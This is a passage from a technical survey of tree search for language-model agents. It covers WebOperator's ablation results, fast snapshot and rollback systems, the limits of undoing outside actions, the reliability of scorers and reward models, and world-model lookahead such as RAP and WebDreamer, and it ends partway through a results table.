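They also describe the trial as a reliable backup when the checks miss a destructive action. This seems too strong. The parallel tab protects the page in the main tab, but both tabs normally use the same account on the same server, so an order placed by a replayed click in the parallel tab is still a real order. Most of the protection comes from re-rooting, which removes known destructive actions from the paths the program might replay.

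### What the search added to WebOperator

Dihan and colleagues added the parts of WebOperator one at a time and tested each version with GPT-4o on 155 WebArena tasks. The task counts below follow from their percentages.

| Version | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 47.7% | 74 |
| + only action types that the page allows | 49.0% | 76 |
| + rejection of invalid actions | 53.5% | 83 |
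| + several candidate actions per step | 52.9% | 82 |
| + merging of equivalent actions | 54.2% | 84 |
| + varied prompts | 54.8% | 85 |
| + plain tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
| + handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 51.6% | 80 |
| + rule for choosing the next action | 58.7% | 91 |
| + trial replay in a parallel tab | 60.0% | 93 |

The full system solved 19 more tasks than the basic agent. Better and more varied actions accounted for 11 of these, before any tree search was added. Plain tree search then lost five tasks, but later additions to the search gained 13, so the search accounted for the other eight.

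Most of the search's improvement came with the rule for choosing the next action, which added 11 solved tasks. Trial replay added two. Checkpoints and the handling of destructive actions added none overall, but the rule uses the distinction between safe and destructive actions, so it might not have worked without them. The table can't separate these effects because the researchers added the parts in a fixed order.

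The results for individual sites suggest why plain tree search did harm. Four of the five tasks it lost were on the forum, where successes fell from 12 to 8 out of 19 tasks. Handling destructive actions and adding checkpoints brought the forum back to 12, as expected if lasting changes had spoiled the search. The same step lost four tasks on the map site. The maps are read-only, so that loss must come from the checkpoints or from chance. With 155 tasks, each overall score has a standard error of about four points, and the figures for single sites are much less certain.

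WebOperator completed 54.6% of all 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2% for WebPilot and 35.8% for Branch-and-Browse. All three used GPT-4o, but WebOperator's prompts could also include examples from a database of earlier interactions with the benchmark's sites. Its basic agent was already strong on the smaller set of tasks, so much of the lead over earlier tree searches probably came from better actions and prompts. WebOperator's score rose from 24.4% with a search budget of five steps per task to 42.7% with ten and 54.6% with twenty.

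About 40% of WebOperator's successful tasks involved at least one backtrack, but fewer than 3% involved five or more. The example with twenty restorations is therefore harsher than WebOperator's usual case. If each action succeeds 98% of the time, two five-action restorations will both succeed about 82% of the time.

### Snapshots that include running programs

Software agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that the designer controls, so the designer can save the files and running programs directly instead of replaying actions. Several systems from 2026 make these snapshots fast enough for tree search.

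DeltaBox saves only what has changed. In the coding searches that Dong and colleagues measured, one step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top. It restores them by selecting an earlier set of layers. To save the memory, it keeps a paused duplicate of the agent's process. It restores the memory by starting a new process from that duplicate, and the two share memory until one of them changes it.

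DeltaBox restores files and memory together. Restoring only the files would leave the running process holding contents that are no longer on the disk, and restoring only the process would leave it with files changed after the point it had returned to.

DeltaBox restored a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if it had discarded the paused duplicate to save memory and had to load a copy from disk. Saving a state took 10.83 milliseconds, but it did so while the agent was waiting for the language model. Copying the files and replaying the actions took 14.2 seconds per restoration. Of that time, 4% went to copying, 45% to restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and 51% to repeating earlier actions. Each search returned to an earlier state about 28 times, which comes to more than six minutes with replay and about a twentieth of a second with DeltaBox.

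Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves files and processes, and adds a way to reverse changes to a remote database. After a rollback, it leaves the agent's context intact and adds a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts, so the agent can remember a mistake after its effects have been undone.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) duplicates a whole running environment, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share every page of memory that neither has changed. TimeTravelContainer runs without administrator rights, whereas DeltaBox needs its own kernel module, which many shared computing clusters would not allow.

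| System | Measured time | Alternative | Effect on the whole workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 1.86 ms to restore | 14.2 s by copying and replay | Saving and restoring added 1–2% to search time, against 64–104% for two sandboxes that save whole virtual machines |
| Planarian | Snapshot overhead ten times lower | Full snapshots | A search with full snapshots took 9% longer |
| TimeTravelContainer | 1.03 s to clone a chip-design session | 86.5 s by saving and reloading | Ten rounds of layout repair ran 8 to 9.7 times faster on large designs, and about twice as fast on small ones |

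The gains for whole searches differ so much partly because a snapshot adds little delay if it finishes while the model is still writing. In the Planarian test, each node needed two model calls, which lasted long enough to cover most of the time that full snapshots took. In the DeltaBox test, the virtual-machine sandboxes paused the agent for about a second at each save. Fast snapshots should therefore matter more as models respond faster or searches branch more often.

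TimeTravelContainer helps most with large programs that are slow to start. On the largest layout, it cut the time for ten rounds of repair from 23.7 hours to 2.5. Sharing memory also lets more branches run at once. Six copies of the smaller chip-design session needed 27.9 GB with separate memory and 12.2 GB with sharing, even after each copy had done some work. The abstract gives savings of 31% to 72%, but two copies of a larger design saved only 24% once they had diverged.

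These experiments measured speed, not whether an agent solved more tasks. The searches used to test DeltaBox and Planarian replayed recorded runs, so the agent made the same choices whichever system saved its state. The tests of TimeTravelContainer ran fixed sequences of tool calls without a language model. Faster restoration lets a search try more branches in the same time, but the extra branches help only if the search can find and recognise a better one.

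Planarian's game experiments do measure success. An agent had 100 steps in total and could return to an earlier snapshot after its character died. Compared with an agent without snapshots, it scored 15 times as high in a Mario game and 1.4 times as high in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. But an agent that took snapshots and could not return to them also scored higher than the one without snapshots. Guo and colleagues included this version because taking snapshots can change the game's timing, so part of the gain may not come from rollback. The agent that could go back also chose which snapshots to return to without a value function or a search rule, so this is evidence for retrying from the middle of a task more than for tree search.

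Desktop agents need the display copied as well. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) duplicates the windows, clipboard and cursor with the rest of the environment, so that two branches can't type into the same window. On desktop tasks, the agent was up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with virtual machine copies, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with a standard Linux tool for saving running programs.

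### What no local snapshot can undo

A snapshot covers only the machine that the agent runs on. If the agent sends an email and the program then restores the machine, the email disappears from the outbox but stays in the recipient's inbox. Restoring the machine also does not undo an order in someone else's shop or a post on a public forum. Huang and colleagues state that TClone does not undo emails or online payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works it examined, only 27 offered any way to roll back.

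Restoring the agent can even make things worse, because the agent forgets what it did after the snapshot. If the snapshot dates from just before a payment, the agent may pay again. The program therefore needs a record of outside actions that it keeps when it restores everything else.

Network connections cause a related problem. If a program duplicates an agent that is logged in to a remote server, the server would treat messages from both copies as part of one connection. It could not determine which copy's message came first, or whether a repeated request was intentional. TClone closes outside connections when it creates a branch, and each branch must reconnect.

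For some services, a program can reverse a change with a second action, called compensation. Planarian does this for a database. It intercepts each command, saves the rows that the command will alter, and records which rows the command adds. To go back, it restores the old values and deletes the added rows, starting with the latest command. It rejects any command it can't reverse this way. On 50 database tasks, the whole procedure added 3% to the completion time.

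Restoring old values works only if nobody else uses the same data. If a colleague has already acted on a wrong entry, correcting the entry doesn't reverse what the colleague did. Shared data also limits parallel search, because two branches that write to one database would interfere with each other. Planarian therefore cuts a duplicated branch off from the database unless the database can create branches of its own.

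Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how far the agent can recover from them. The examples here are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a product page |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state that nobody else has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
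| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Regaining access to a locked account |
| Irreversible | Impossible | Sending confidential text to a stranger |

Two researchers labelled 536 tools that agents can call, and put 333 in the first class and 115 in the last. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a selection with an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original label, and 67 were more severe. A tool's class also depends on circumstances, since an edited file can be restored only if somebody has saved a copy. A search that relies on a fixed list of safe tools may therefore treat some lasting changes as reversible.

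The remaining option is to hold such actions back. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting a branch's network access, delaying outside actions until the search has chosen a branch, or asking a person for approval. On a shopping site, each branch could fill a basket and stop at the checkout page. The search would compare those pages, and the agent would then place one order. But no branch would reach the page after the order, so the search would have to choose without knowing whether the payment would go through or the item was still in stock.

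## How to score the branches

A search needs reliable scores to compare several checkout pages and buy from one. These scores can come from the model's evaluation of its own text or of an observation, or from an external check such as a test or a final reward.

Before an agent posts a comment on a forum, the model can rate a plan such as "open the thread, write the comment, press Post". It rates the plan with the same knowledge it used to write the plan, so if it doesn't know that the forum requires a login, it will probably rate the plan too highly. After the agent presses Post, the model can rate the resulting page, which may be a login page. An external check would look for the comment in the forum's database, and its result would not depend on the model's opinion.

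An observation does not by itself show whether the agent has made progress. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a similar task, in which the agent must leave the thread to log in and then come back. The login page looks like a step away from the goal, although it is a necessary one. A wrong click may do almost no harm if the agent can go back. An agent's actions are not clearly right or wrong in the way that steps in a mathematical argument are, so the scorer has to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed from the new page.

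Some scorers rate an action before the agent takes it. In WebOperator (Dihan et al.), the model writes a checklist of sub-goals at the start of the task, and the scorer estimates how much each candidate action would help complete the checklist.

External checks, where they exist, are more reliable than a model's judgement, but most can score only finished attempts, as with the true reward that Koh and colleagues tried. Judgement is a poor substitute when the answer depends on running something. For example, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that a model that reads code without running it can't see an edge case that fails a hidden test.

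### How false acceptances limit a search

Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects complete attempts, and the program submits the first one it accepts. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the rate at which the scorer accepts right ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Each new attempt is then right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. A rejection only postpones the decision, so the first accepted attempt is right with probability

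pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

More attempts make it likelier that the scorer accepts something, but they don't change this ratio. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance of accepting any one attempt, the program submits a right answer within N attempts with probability

(pt / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a program that draws N attempts and picks one of the accepted attempts at random. The table uses a fairly good scorer, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

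| Attempts | p = 0.2: at least one is right | p = 0.2: submits a right one | p = 0.02: at least one is right | p = 0.02: submits a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 33% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |

On the harder task, 100 attempts will usually include a right one, but the program submits a right one at most 16% of the time. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by t/f, where t is the share of right attempts accepted and f is the share of wrong attempts accepted. Here t/f is 9, which raises the odds from 1:49 to only 9:49. Accepting every right attempt would raise the 16% limit to 17%, while cutting f to 0.01 would raise it to 65%.

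The formula describes best-of-n better than tree search, because it assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, with the same p, t and f each time. Branches of a tree share their early steps, so they are not independent. One wrong choice near the root can ruin every branch below it, and one misleading page can make the scorer misjudge every branch that contains it. But a search that abandons bad branches early can raise p, and with it the ceiling.

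It also applies to one task at a time. If p is 0.38 on half of the tasks and 0.02 on the other half, the ceiling over all the tasks is 50%, not the 69% that the average p of 0.2 would give. The easy tasks get an accepted answer within a few attempts, and acceptances on the hard tasks are more often wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code generation, where the rate of false positives rose with the number of attempts. Once wrong answers were penalized, extra attempts could do more harm than good.

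Real judges can be much worse than the one in the table. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges on MATH-500. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so an acceptance less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. Taking the majority of nine such calls hardly changed these rates, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra calls did help on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where nine calls instead of one raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples per question. Repeated judgements, like the 20 per page in the web search of Koh and colleagues, can average out random variation, but they can't correct a mistake that the judges make nearly every time.

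A program can instead submit the attempt with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by the share of top-scoring attempts that are correct, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted attempts. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines many weak scorers. The method was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% for the accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA it was correct on only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

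These rates can change when the agent's model changes. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model. Anyone who upgrades an agent's model should therefore measure the rates again on a small set of labelled tasks.

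### How accurate the scorer must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found that tree search starts to beat re-ranking when the scorer is 90% accurate. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries for questions from Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K. Re-ranking, or best-of-n, chose among five complete programs. Tree search built a program one clause or line at a time, scoring each step by completing the partial program in several ways and taking the best score among the results.

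To control the scorer's accuracy, the researchers used a simulated scorer that computed each score from the correct answer, then reversed it with a set probability. When the scorer left at most 80% of scores unchanged, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

They then measured real models by how often each one gave a right program a higher score than a wrong one. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

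| What the scorer uses | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's text | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| The text, and a check that the program runs | 84.8% | 86.3% | 73.2% |
| The text, the check and the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

Execution helped most with the database queries. In 25 of 50 sampled pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had misjudged, it had picked a query that could not run. Giving the model the output helped further, although the output alone doesn't show whether a query answers the question.

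Although GPT-3.5 now reached about 90% on this test for both database collections, tree search still did not clearly beat re-ranking. Tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider questions and 22.7% of the Bird questions, compared with 67.0% and 22.3% for re-ranking. One likely reason is that the simulated scorer made random errors, while a real one tends to repeat its errors. Chen and colleagues observed that when a wrong partial program got a high score, the search committed to it and explored little else. The test pairs also came from a fixed set, while a search keeps producing new programs that the scorer can misjudge.

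Even with a perfect scorer, tree search beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider, 76.2% to 71.0%. Some of the remaining failures came from the search itself. Before it had found a correct program, every step scored 0, so it had no way to choose between them.

Later work supports the finding that the success of tree search depends on its scorer, but it doesn't establish 90% accuracy as a universal threshold. That figure came from one older model writing short programs, with simulated scorer errors. Several later searches improved results with scorers that were probably less than 90% accurate, although few studies compared these searches with re-ranking using the same amount of compute.

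### What scores add to a tree

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures what a tree contributes without scores. Its method, Budget-Aware Value Tree Search (BAVT), answers questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, with a fixed limit on tool calls and output tokens. The baseline, parallel sampling, runs independent attempts until it has used the same budget, then takes the majority answer.

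In BAVT, one model both proposes the actions and scores the results. Because models tend to overrate their own work, the scorer estimates how much the latest step contributed, instead of rescoring the whole attempt, and adds that estimate to the parent's value. The search continues from that step if it helped and tries a different query if it added nothing. Once the value passes a threshold, the model writes an answer.

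The program picks the next node at random, with a probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

Here V is the node's value and r is the share of the budget that remains, in tool calls or tokens, whichever is scarcer. If two nodes have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the search picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 94% with a quarter left. The search explores early and concentrates on its best branches later, like the budget-guided MCTS of Miyamoto and colleagues.

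The researchers added the parts one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B with up to ten tool calls and 4,000 output tokens per question. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, averaged here over four sets of questions.

| Version | Exact match | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 0.268 | |
| Tree with random choice of nodes | 0.215 | −0.053 |
| + step values | 0.309 | +0.094 |
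| + budget-aware choice | 0.388 | +0.079 |

Without step values, the tree did worse than parallel sampling because it spread a small budget over many branches and finished few of them well. Adding step values alone made it do better than parallel sampling. The further gain from budget-aware choice ranged from 0.028 on one set of questions to 0.148 on another. Budget-aware choice relies on the step values, so its gain also depends on the scorer.

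The full method reached 0.338 with five tool calls, slightly more than the 0.334 that parallel sampling reached with twenty. But parallel sampling chose its answers by majority vote, so measuring how much of the advantage comes from the tree would also require letting BAVT's scorer choose among the parallel attempts.

### Training a value function

BAVT gets its scores by prompting an ordinary model. The alternative is to train a scorer on what happened after earlier actions. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, did this for WebShop, for simulated household tasks in ALFWorld and for simulated science experiments in SciWorld. These environments give a reward only at the end of an attempt, so the researchers had to work out a value for each earlier step:

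1. They trained Llama-2-7B on expert demonstrations.
2. The trained agent explored each training task as a tree and recorded the final rewards.
3. A program passed these rewards back up the tree.
4. A second model learned to predict the resulting values.

The value of an action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ that the agent tried there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one search query leads to two product pages, and buying the products earns 0.4 and 1.0. With γ = 0.9, opening the better page is worth 0.9 and typing the query is worth 0.81. As in Agent Alpha, taking the maximum keeps the poor product from lowering the query's value.

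On a new task, the agent samples several actions at each step and executes the one with the highest predicted value. It uses no true reward and never backtracks. At the same search budget, it beat best-of-6, which ran six complete attempts and used the true reward to pick the best, by 70.3 to 67.9 on WebShop and 82.8 to 69.4 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The trained scorer can steer the agent away from a mistake during an attempt, which best-of-6 can't do because it only chooses among finished attempts. Lin and colleagues did not compare their scorer with a prompted one, so the results don't show how much the training added.

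*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) trains a language model to score pages without using any true rewards. From each page, the program tries several actions in the real environment, and the current model rates the pages that follow. The highest rating, after a discount, becomes the training target for the original page. The model also learns to write down the best next action, the page it leads to and the reason for its rating before it gives a number.

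Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples from 50 WebShop tasks and tested on 500 other tasks. At each step, the agent took the action with the highest score.

| Model that proposes actions | Untrained 8B scorer | Trained 8B scorer | GPT-4o as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4% | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Training raised success by 10 to 15 points. When GPT-4o proposed the actions, the small scorer matched GPT-4o's own judgement. These figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so they overstate what an agent would achieve with one attempt. The comparison between scorers is still fair because all of them had three attempts.

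The trained scorer also made the search cheaper. An agent that used GPT-3.5 to propose actions cost about a tenth as much with the trained scorer as with GPT-4o as the scorer, and about 1/37 as much as LATS. It visited half as many pages as LATS and, unlike LATS, did not have to buy products during the search to obtain a reward.

What the scorer learns to predict also matters. An outcome reward model learns to predict only whether a complete attempt succeeds. Xi and colleagues trained AgentPRM to predict two things at each step: the chance of eventual success, which they call promise, and how much the latest action changed that chance, which they call progress. They used it in a beam search on WebShop with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. In the table, "4 × 4" means the search kept four nodes and tried four actions from each.

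| What the scorer predicts | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the whole attempt | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Promise | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Promise and progress | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |

A model of this size scored 30.5 when trained on demonstrations and run without search. Search with the outcome scorer did worse at every beam width, and worst at the widest. A wider beam offers more actions that a poor scorer can overrate, so more search can select for the scorer's mistakes. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score also fell at the widest setting, from 59.0 to 54.5, when the scorer predicted only promise, but it rose from 72.5 to 76.0 with AgentPRM.

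### Step-level reward models in 2026

Step-level reward models, also called process reward models, score individual actions. AgentPRM is one example. In comparisons from 2026, these trained models often outperform prompted frontier models despite being much smaller.

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter scorer for web agents that compares two actions at a time. The scorer writes down what matters for the task on the current page, judges both actions by those principles, and then names the better one. The researchers trained it first on explanations written by OpenAI's o3, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices.

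WebArbiter is a model trained to score web agents' actions. On its benchmark of 1,150 decisions, each with one right action and four wrong ones, it ranked the right action first 74.6% of the time, 9.1 percentage points more than GPT-5. When it guided a search on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the success rate was up to 6.4 points higher than with the best earlier trained scorer for web agents.

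The benchmark also shows that models with similar accuracy on pairs can differ much more when choosing among more actions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both chose correctly between two actions about 82% of the time, but GPT-5 found the best of five in 65.5% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.9%. If a search expands five actions per node, its scorer should therefore be tested on sets of five.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 decisions for agents that call software tools, each with one right and one wrong action, so guessing would score 50%. In one example, the agent has to copy files into a backup folder. The copy command only works within the current folder, so the agent must change folders first. A scorer that ignores this rule would score the wrong action higher because it looks sensible.

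| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |

Training raised the small model's average by 29 points and put it ahead of GPT-5. But GPT-5 did better on three of the four sources, and the trained model's lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two sources that supplied its training examples. GPT-5's below-chance score on BFCL is also puzzling, because it was one of three models that the researchers used to check the labels. The improvement over the untrained model is therefore much better established than the advantage over GPT-5.

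Li and colleagues also used various scorers to choose among eight candidates in GTA and BFCL. Scorers with higher accuracy on the benchmark brought larger gains, while those below 50% often made the agent worse. Existing reward models for mathematics and web browsing were 49% to 53% accurate, so a scorer that works in one kind of environment may be useless in another.

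## Predicting what an action will do instead of taking it

A search can also branch on actions without executing them. A world model, usually a language model with its own prompt, takes the current page and a proposed click as input and predicts what would change. Each node of the tree holds a predicted state, and the real website stays on the same page while the search runs.

Predicting an action's result instead of taking the action removes most of the difficulty of backtracking. A predicted state is text, so the search can return to it without resetting the environment or restoring a snapshot. The search can also continue past a shop's checkout page, where a search using real actions would have to stop, because a predicted order sends nothing to the shop.

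In the canned-fruit task, a model can predict fairly well that clicking "compare" adds the can to the list, because most shops work that way. But it can't know whether this shop sells another fruit of the same brand, so if it predicts that the search results show one, it is guessing. When the same model proposes the actions and predicts their results, its predictions can bring out consequences, as further reasoning can, but they can't add facts about the site. A separately trained world model can contribute more, because its training may have included observations of how real sites behave.

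### RAP: one model in two roles

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduces Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses a single language model as both agent and world model. RAP runs MCTS with the usual UCT rule. To expand a node, the model proposes actions using one prompt and predicts the state after each action using another. The simulation continues in the same way to the end of the plan, and RAP then passes the rewards back up the tree.

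The reward for a step can combine several terms:

- Likelihood: the log-probability that the model gives to the action.
- Confidence: the model predicts the next state several times, and the reward is the share of predictions that agree with the most common one.
- Self-evaluation: the program asks the model whether the step is correct, and the reward is the probability of "Yes".
- A rule for the task, such as the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets.

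Only the last term is a rule that doesn't depend on the model's own evaluation, and it is still applied to a state the model predicted. For Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks one at a time, the researchers used the likelihood and the goal conditions, with a very large bonus for meeting all the conditions.

Suppose a red, an orange and a blue block stand on a table, and the goal is to have red on blue and orange on red. The model may start by stacking orange on red, which meets one of the two conditions after two actions. But red can't move with orange on top of it, so the agent would have to take orange off, and the whole plan would need eight actions instead of four. If the tree has a depth limit of four, every path from this start ends with at most one condition met, so the value of starting this way stays low. In a later round, the search tries moving red onto blue and then orange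 onto red, which meets both conditions and earns the bonus. Hao and colleagues show a similar case, in which chain-of-thought put orange on red first and got stuck. RAP made the same mistake in its early rounds, then found a plan that worked.

They tested RAP with LLaMA-33B on 201 problems, grouped by the number of actions in the shortest solution.

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
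| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought, any of 10 plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought with GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP chose only among moves that were legal in the predicted state, and its reward included a goal check at every step. The chains had neither advantage, so the table doesn't show how much the predictions contributed by themselves.

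Blocksworld is also close to an ideal case for a world model. The problem describes every block, and the rules fix the result of every move, so a careful model can predict the next state exactly. A web agent has no such rules, and most of a website's contents are on pages it hasn't opened. On HumanEval, RAP scored lower than LATS, which could run the programs it wrote.

### WebDreamer: predict, act, look again

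WebDreamer, the method of Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applies the idea to websites. For each decision, it goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes several actions, and a second prompt removes those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, the world model describes how the page would change.
3. To look further ahead, the model imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes the effect of that one too.
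4. A judge, which is another prompt, rates each simulated path on the same scale from 0 to 1 that Koh and colleagues used for real pages. The score is an average over several simulations and ratings.
5. The agent executes only the first action of the best path, observes the real page and starts again at step 1.

In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. It imagines two steps for each option. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it and discards the rest of the imagined path. This procedure, called model predictive control, keeps a wrong prediction from carrying over into the next decision.

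Predicting an action's effects protects only against actions that the search rejects. If the judge gives the highest score to a path that begins with a purchase, the agent makes the purchase and has no tree of real states through which to backtrack. Destructive actions therefore still need a person's approval or some other check.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that doesn't search and one that uses Koh and colleagues' best-first search, which takes actions on the site itself. All three agents used GPT-4o on 233 VisualWebArena tasks.

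| | No search | WebDreamer | Search by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Actions per task: classifieds | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Actions per task: forum | 5.1 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
| Actions per task: shop | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| Seconds per task: classifieds | 68 | 184 | 749 |
| Seconds per task: forum | 84 | 234 | 972 |
| Seconds per task: shop | 88 | 179 | 786 |

Searching by taking actions solved 20 more tasks than the agent without search, and WebDreamer solved 13 or 14 more. (The count is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives WebDreamer's success rate as 23.2%, a difference of one task.) Prediction therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the gain in roughly a quarter of the time. The gap of six or seven tasks between the two methods could be due to chance. Prediction would save less time compared with a search that restored earlier states from fast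 snapshots instead of replaying actions.

The program can't reset the server on live websites, so the only baseline for WebDreamer there was the agent without search. WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live.

Some of this gain could have come from comparing several actions rather than from the predictions. To check, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the judge rate the proposed actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this helped only a little and performed much worse than the full method, so the written predictions were useful for this judge.

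### How prediction errors compound with depth

Errors build up along a path of predictions, as they do along a path of replayed actions. If each prediction is right with probability q, independently of the others, all d predictions are right with probability q^d. At 90% per step, the chance that the whole path is right is 81% for two steps, 73% for three and 59% for five. When an agent acts, a new observation replaces the prediction at every step, so prediction errors don't build up.

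Looking further ahead also has a benefit, because some mistakes only become visible after several steps. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions, one of which is better. Let v be the share of such decisions in which d steps of correct prediction would show which one. The agent needs 2d correct predictions, d for each action, and otherwise picks at random. It then chooses the better action with probability

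1/2 + v · q^(2d) / 2

The values of v in this table are invented.

| Depth d | v | q = 100% | q = 90% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 70% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 85% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 90% | 71% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 95% | 66% | 55% |

With perfect predictions, a deeper search is always better. The best depth is two with 90% accuracy and one with 80%. The model overstates the harm from prediction errors, since many of them, such as a wrong advertisement on a predicted page, wouldn't affect the choice of action.

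Shallow prediction has mostly worked best in experiments. At depths of one, two and three, WebDreamer beat the agent without search on Online-Mind2Web, but it did best at depth one. Gu and colleagues trace the decline mainly to step 3, where the model generated useful next actions that weren't available on the predicted page. Every branch was then more likely to be rated as promising, so the judge could no longer distinguish between them.

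*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent on an Android phone picked the recorded reference action. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, predictions raised this share by 2.5 percentage points at a depth of one, 1.8 at two and 1.9 at three. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is evidence that extra depth did not help, rather than that it did harm.

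Errors also add up over a task even when each prediction covers only one step. Gu and colleagues collected 141 decisions from 44 tasks. With GPT-4o as the world model, the right action scored at least as high as every wrong one in 80.9% of decisions, but it did so at every decision in only 52.3% of tasks. That is close to the 51% expected if errors were independent, given an average of 3.2 decisions per task (0.809^3.2 ≈ 0.51).

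### Agents with tutorials

A world model could help an agent by predicting what an action will do, or just by reminding it how a program works. A tutorial gives the same reminder without predicting anything. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether predictions still helped agents that had a tutorial.

Each of 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 169 tasks in scientific software from ScienceBoard was paired with one tutorial. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, annotators found a tutorial online and confirmed that following it completed the task. For the other 419 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the task and its first screenshot, and wrote the tutorial after searching the web.

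In the basic agent, a model proposes three actions at each step and the same model, as judge, picks one. The researchers gave both roles the tutorial, then added one of two kinds of lookahead for the judge:

- Text predictions, which the same model wrote without extra training, following an earlier method called R-WoM.
- Real future screenshots. The program saved the virtual machine, executed each candidate, recorded the result and restored the machine.

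The real screenshots show what a perfect world model would predict. Obtaining them also amounts to a short environment search at every step. The table shows average success over three runs, with a limit of 50 steps on OSWorld.

| Help for the agent | OSWorld, Qwen3-VL-32B | OSWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceBoard, Qwen3-VL-32B | ScienceBoard, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 65.1% | 18.3% | 30.4% |
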